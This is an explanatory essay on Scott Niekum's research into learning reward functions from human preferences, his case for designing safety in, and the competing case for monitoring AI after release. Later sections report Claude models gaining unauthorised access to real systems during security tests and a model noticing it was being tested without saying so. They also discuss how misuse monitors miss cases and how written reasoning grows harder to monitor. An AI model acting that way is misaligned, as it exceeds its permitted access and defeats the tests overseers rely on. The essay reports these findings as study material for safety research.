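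In a December 2023 talk, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox applied the same argument to chatbots. Developers had people compare single responses and called the fitted function a reward. They then trained the chatbot to maximise it for each response separately, as if the conversation ended there. That amounts to setting γ to 0, which is an odd choice for a conversation with many turns. If the learned function is really A\*, the same code trains the chatbot to pick the response with the highest advantage. This is correct whatever γ is, because V\* and Q\* already account for the rest of the conversation.

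Knox only hypothesized that annotators choose by regret, and the delivery game provides little evidence of how they judge text. His argument matters in practice if people compare longer stretches of conversation, because with γ at 0, partial return would ignore every response after the first, whereas regret would count them all.

Regret also takes a lot of computation to work out, because every new guess at the reward function requires solving the task again, as with Niekum's early bounds. Contrastive Preference Learning (2024), which Niekum co-wrote, avoids this repeated solving by fitting a policy to regret-based preferences without learning a reward function first. Knox described it as a generalisation of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. He said that it worked on simulated robot manipulation tasks.

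### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to get people to form preferences the way a model assumes, instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with versions of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The January 2025 preprint lists Niekum as an author, but the 2026 journal version does not. The researchers showed people each segment's partial return or regret, taught them to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question. The reworded question was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return.

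| Change | Aimed at partial return | Aimed at regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the number | Answers shifted; better rewards learned | Answers shifted; better rewards learned |
| Teaching it in the same game | Answers shifted; worse rewards learned | Answers shifted; better rewards learned |
| Teaching it in a different game | Answers shifted; better rewards learned | No clear shift; better rewards learned |
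| Rewording the question | Small shift; better rewards learned | Slight shift, possibly chance; better rewards learned |

The experiment that displayed a number calculated from the true reward function had about 40 people per group, and the other experiments had only nine or ten. Displaying that number is impossible in practice, because nobody has the true reward function. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a game with random teleports, a question designed to promote a third preference model significantly shifted people towards the regret model instead.

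Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train people to give the answers an algorithm expects, which may seem a circular way to achieve alignment. They reply that the training leaves a person's reward function alone and changes only how the person uses it to state a preference. A doctor does something similar by explaining what each number on a pain scale means. The reply is convincing for the delivery game, where everyone had been given a score to maximise and the researchers could check the learned rewards against it. It is weaker where people work out what they want while answering, since the training might then influence what they want.

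Getting people to conform to a preference model helps only if that model preserves the information the system needs. People taught to judge by partial return did so, but the learned rewards got worse, which the researchers attribute to partial return's identifiability problems.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, with Niekum as senior author, would ask people for more information instead. An ordinary comparison shows that someone prefers A to B, but not by how much. Numerical ratings could fill the gap, but people use rating scales inconsistently. So Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. If preferring A to B is stronger than preferring C to D, then

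r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

During training, the gap between C and D is used as the minimum gap between A and B. One such question would show whether the gamble described earlier is worth taking, because winning beats safety by either 11 or 9, while safety beats losing by 10.

They tested the idea on a small language model with DPO. When another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied the comparisons of strength, a reward model judged the new method's responses better than ordinary DPO's 62% of the time. A version of DPO that used numerical scores won 57% of the time. When the comparisons came from the dataset's own scores, the lead was only 62.4% to 61.3%, within the margin of error. Those scores also came from language models, so these tests don't show that people find it easier to compare preferences than to rate responses.

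### Learning the link from data

Schwarzer and colleagues drop the explicit model of human behaviour. They start from Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how they try to get it. Someone who loses at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. So Schwarzer and colleagues collect behaviour on tasks where the true reward is known, and train a neural network to predict the reward from the behaviour. One part of the network summarises what the person did, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any situation.

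They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this does as well as possible with the behaviour available. The main condition is that people behave the same way in training and in use. The behaviour can be clumsy or misdirected as long as it carries some information about the goal. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, the demonstrations only reached towards the target and never picked anything up. The method still closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for training on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

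The demonstrators were programs, and the method needed a lot of labelled data. The gesture experiment used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In a related test with misleading demonstrations, training on 80 tasks with 100 labels per task produced almost no progress. When the labels didn't cover situations that the robot later reached, the network sometimes learned rewards that the robot could exploit, much as with the ladder. Schwarzer and colleagues say that getting reward labels outside a simulator is an open problem. Their method avoids assuming how people behave, but it needs many cases where someone already knows what people want.

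### Whether preferences are the right target

Every preference model above assumes a stable reward function behind a person's choices. Hannah Rose Kirk questions this in a talk, *Putting the H Back in RLHF*. She argues against treating values and preferences as universal or independent of context, and asks what should happen when people disagree. Her PRISM dataset records people's ratings with detailed information about the raters.

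The usual formula hides such disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators firmly prefer answer A and 30% firmly prefer answer B. The best-fitting difference in reward is about 0.85, the same as if everyone slightly preferred A and sometimes chose B by mistake. Training then favours A, and the fitted reward doesn't show that 30% of annotators firmly disagreed. Switching from partial return to regret doesn't help, because the regret formula also has only one reward function. Niekum and his fellow organisers accept part of this criticism. In their workshop announcement, they list homogeneity among the questionable assumptions and invite ideas from social choice, the study of how groups make decisions.

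People's answers can also change when their aims have not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found this when they reworded a question, and they propose designing the question carefully. That works if the person has a fixed aim, as in the delivery game. It doesn't help if the person's aims change over time or their choices go against their own values. A person who values honesty may still pick the more flattering of two answers, and both preference models would then count flattery as something the person wants. Schwarzer's method could in principle learn to correct for this, but only from examples where someone had already established that the person wanted honesty.

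## Why Niekum says safety must be designed in

Most of Niekum's research is about working out an AI system's reward function, bounding its losses and testing it before it reaches the public. He explains why in a short profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asks researchers why they care about "AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of human extinction or a disaster on that scale caused by AI. Niekum answers as an engineer and does not mention extinction.

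### The argument step by step

Companies are developing and releasing AI rapidly, and Niekum thinks some of the resulting problems, including alignment failures, safety concerns and harms to society, probably cannot be fixed after the fact. He thinks many are best addressed during design, for example by using learning methods that account for risk and by building models explicitly to support auditing. By the time many harms appear, he argues, it will be too late to change the underlying technologies or the "entrenched community practices" that led to them, so research on safer building blocks has to begin now.

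Niekum words his claim cautiously, saying that "not all" problems can "likely" be fixed later, which leaves open that many can be. His conclusion is only about when to do the research, and he does not ask anyone to stop releasing AI. This position is much easier to defend than the claim that only good design can make AI safe.

One entrenched practice in Niekum's own field is to assume that people choose by partial return. Most systems still do this, although regret predicted people's choices better in the delivery game. The practice may do chatbots little harm, though, if Knox is right that the code used to train them also suits regret.

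When asked for examples of relevant research, Niekum lists reward inference from human preferences, probabilistic performance guarantees, and efficient verification of agent alignment. He doesn't say which step of the argument each one supports, but guarantees are an obvious case of risk-aware learning, and verification is a kind of auditing. Reward inference comes before both because it determines what the system will pursue.

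Verification is an imperfect example of designing safety in, because the driver's test examines an existing agent and is not a design method. Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning is a much better example of building for audit. Still, Niekum opposes waiting for harm and then reacting, and testing an agent before release avoids that even if its designers did nothing to prepare for the test.

Other researchers want stronger safety guarantees than Niekum's. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported it, saying that researchers must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Niekum's guarantees allow failure at a stated rate, so even a perfect version of his programme would not meet Bengio's standard.

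### Extinction and present harms

In May 2023, Niekum signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their concerns about such risks and to show how many shared them. Andrew Barto, Niekum's doctoral supervisor, also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

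In the National Public Radio interview carried by Michigan Public, Niekum discussed some of what the sentence leaves out about how AI might cause extinction and what anyone should do about it. He said that AI had "huge upsides" if people could control it, but that work on safety, regulation and reducing harm had fallen far behind AI's growing abilities. He said researchers needed time and resources to catch up. The danger he described was the same as in the example of the robot with the ladder, but with self-driving cars or AI weapon systems in place of the robot.

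Asked about harms that had already happened, Niekum said many fall more heavily on minorities. Facial recognition works less well on Black people and has led to false arrests. AI systems have also amplified misinformation. "But it's a spectrum," he added, and he expected the risks to become more varied and more severe as systems became more capable.

His later broadcasts were about more immediate problems. In August 2023 he joined a panel on the Boston radio station WBUR (2023) about AI's effects on art, ownership and racial bias. The other guests came from Boston University, Berklee and Emerson, according to Emerson Today's *Clarke on AI Implications for Art* (2023). In January 2024 he appeared on the BBC World Service in The Real Story's *Will artificial intelligence erode our rights?* (2024), which covered privacy, democracy, inequality and the European Union's AI Act. The broadcasters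 chose these subjects, so the choice of subjects is weak evidence of his priorities.

Critics of the extinction statement said that it drew attention away from such problems. Vice reported that some AI researchers and ethicists thought it fed a hypothetical fear, while many of the real problems were caused by people who had signed it. A 2023 editorial in Nature criticized "doomsday talk" more broadly, arguing that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Neither piece was aimed at Niekum.

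In his interview, Niekum gives a good answer to anyone who thinks the signatories ignored present harms, but it does not fully answer the critics. They object to the statement's effect, and far more people will have seen its one sentence than heard him explain it.

*Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people exposed to stories of existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate problems "largely unsupported", since attention to those problems has held steady or grown. The 2026 review points out that an experiment on individuals can't settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The experiment also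 doesn't test *Nature*'s claim about a race between countries.

The philosophical case for treating the two kinds of risk together is stronger than the case for choosing between them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both, and about how they are connected. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms, a view close to Niekum's "spectrum".

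But the same methods may not work for every risk on the spectrum. A badly specified reward explains the ladder and might explain a weapon that follows orders too literally. It doesn't explain a false arrest well, because the aim of matching the face was clear enough and the system was less accurate for some people. Better reward inference would not have helped there, but a performance guarantee might have, if the designers had limited errors for each group separately and not just on average.

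### What the alignment course covers

According to Niekum's CV, the graduate course CS 690S was called Human-Centric Machine Learning in spring 2024. By spring 2026, he was teaching AI Alignment under the same number. The course page lists 23 classes between the opening overview and the students' final presentations.

| Subject | Classes | Topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 5 | Copying a demonstrator's actions and the limits of doing so; reinforcement learning; reward hacking; interactive learning |
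| Inverse reinforcement learning | 4 | The basic method; maximum-entropy and Bayesian versions; occupancy matching |
| Cooperation and corrigibility | 1 | Agents that work with people and accept correction |
| Learning from feedback | 6 | Direct and indirect RLHF; models of human preference; performance guarantees; feedback from AI; reward design |
| Other alignment and safety topics | 7 | Mechanistic interpretability; circuit breakers and unlearning; AI risks; red teaming; adversarial robustness; deception; scalable oversight |

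In the last row, mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out what a neural network is computing internally. Circuit breakers interrupt a model when its internal state is heading towards harmful output, and unlearning removes knowledge from a trained model. Red teams attack a system to find its faults. Scalable oversight means supervising AI whose work people can't easily check for themselves.

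Niekum comes close to defining alignment in his course description, although he says there that he wants to give a broad overview "rather than adhering to any particular definition of alignment". He writes that researchers in ordinary machine learning take the objective as given, whereas alignment researchers study how hard it is to specify or learn that objective. By that definition, reward learning would make up nearly all of alignment research.

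The schedule is broader. Ten of the 23 classes are about inferring rewards or learning from feedback, and most of the first 16 lead up to that or follow from it. The last seven are mostly about problems that would remain even if reward inference worked well. A network can be opaque or fail under attack, whatever reward function its makers intended. So Niekum seems to treat reward learning as the core of alignment but not all of it. A syllabus also reflects what a professor knows best, and Niekum has worked on reward inference for over a decade.

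The National Science Foundation is giving Niekum $599,969 from September 2025 to August 2028 for a project called "Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment". The project description includes his usual criticism that RLHF relies on very strong assumptions about what people's preferences mean.

Two classes in the course cover unlearning, circuit breakers and red teaming, which all work on models that already exist. Niekum's profile therefore probably doesn't mean that he considers after-the-fact methods a waste of time.

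### The case for fixing problems later

Designers cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. This is the main reason to monitor a system after release, and AI companies now rely heavily on such monitoring. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe one method that Anthropic uses on its Claude models. After each response, the model receives a short added instruction to assess the conversation and report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it.

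On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed and that no reward function fixed in advance could have found.

These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so harms that both miss don't count against the method. A 1% error rate is also large when harm is rare. If 1,000 conversations in a million were harmful, the method would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones. Nobody could read all of these, so the urgency scores matter.

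Developers can also add auditing to a model that wasn't designed for it, which challenges Niekum more directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a finished language model. One copy describes in words a list of numbers from inside the original model. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it, an ability that a lying agent could use to pass a driver's test.

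The tool doesn't provide what Niekum would call a guarantee. Its training rewards reconstruction rather than directly rewarding true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

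Lindsey's reason counts against relying on late auditing. The easiest way to monitor a model is to read its output and written reasoning, and he expects this to catch less as models do more of their work internally. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also cannot count on having a complete account of a finished network in time. Lindsey's team has shifted its focus away from that goal, and Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

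Anthropic's account of some recent failures partly supports Niekum. In July 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in documents about earlier models, so noticing them had not been enough to remove them. The company has since improved its containment and monitoring, but says that lasting progress also depends on understanding how misalignment arises. The incidents are weaker evidence about monitoring in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

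Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows the limits of later safeguards most clearly. If a model is misaligned only in some contexts, or in ways Anthropic already knows about, the report rates catastrophic harm from most internal uses as "likely to be mitigated". If the misalignment is pervasive and unknown, mitigation is only "somewhat likely". For that case, Anthropic relies mainly on its judgment that such misalignment is very unlikely, which it bases on how it trained and tested the models. So even a company with extensive monitoring depends mostly on what happened before release when the danger is greatest.

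Niekum's claim about entrenchment is harder to assess. Companies replace their models within months, so they can use what they learn from one model's failures to train the next. The underlying technology changes too. Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay he calls a working hypothesis. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. He reports that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons become easy to interpret with ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data.

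There, the basic technology changed for the better after many people had adopted it. But the engineers who made those changes were trying to help deep networks learn, and the readability was an accident. Written reasoning has also been getting less useful to monitors without anyone planning it. If these cases are typical, how easily people can audit AI currently depends on side effects of other decisions, which is a good reason to make ease of auditing a design goal.

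Design methods are far from ready to replace monitors, though. Niekum and his co-authors have tested their safety guarantee on a small language model and Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning on simulated control tasks, while Zhang and colleagues' monitor already runs on a leading commercial model. A developer who accepted every step of Niekum's argument would still need monitors today. That is consistent with his conclusion, which is only that the research should start early. But if he is right about entrenchment, his own methods need to scale up before developers settle on something else.
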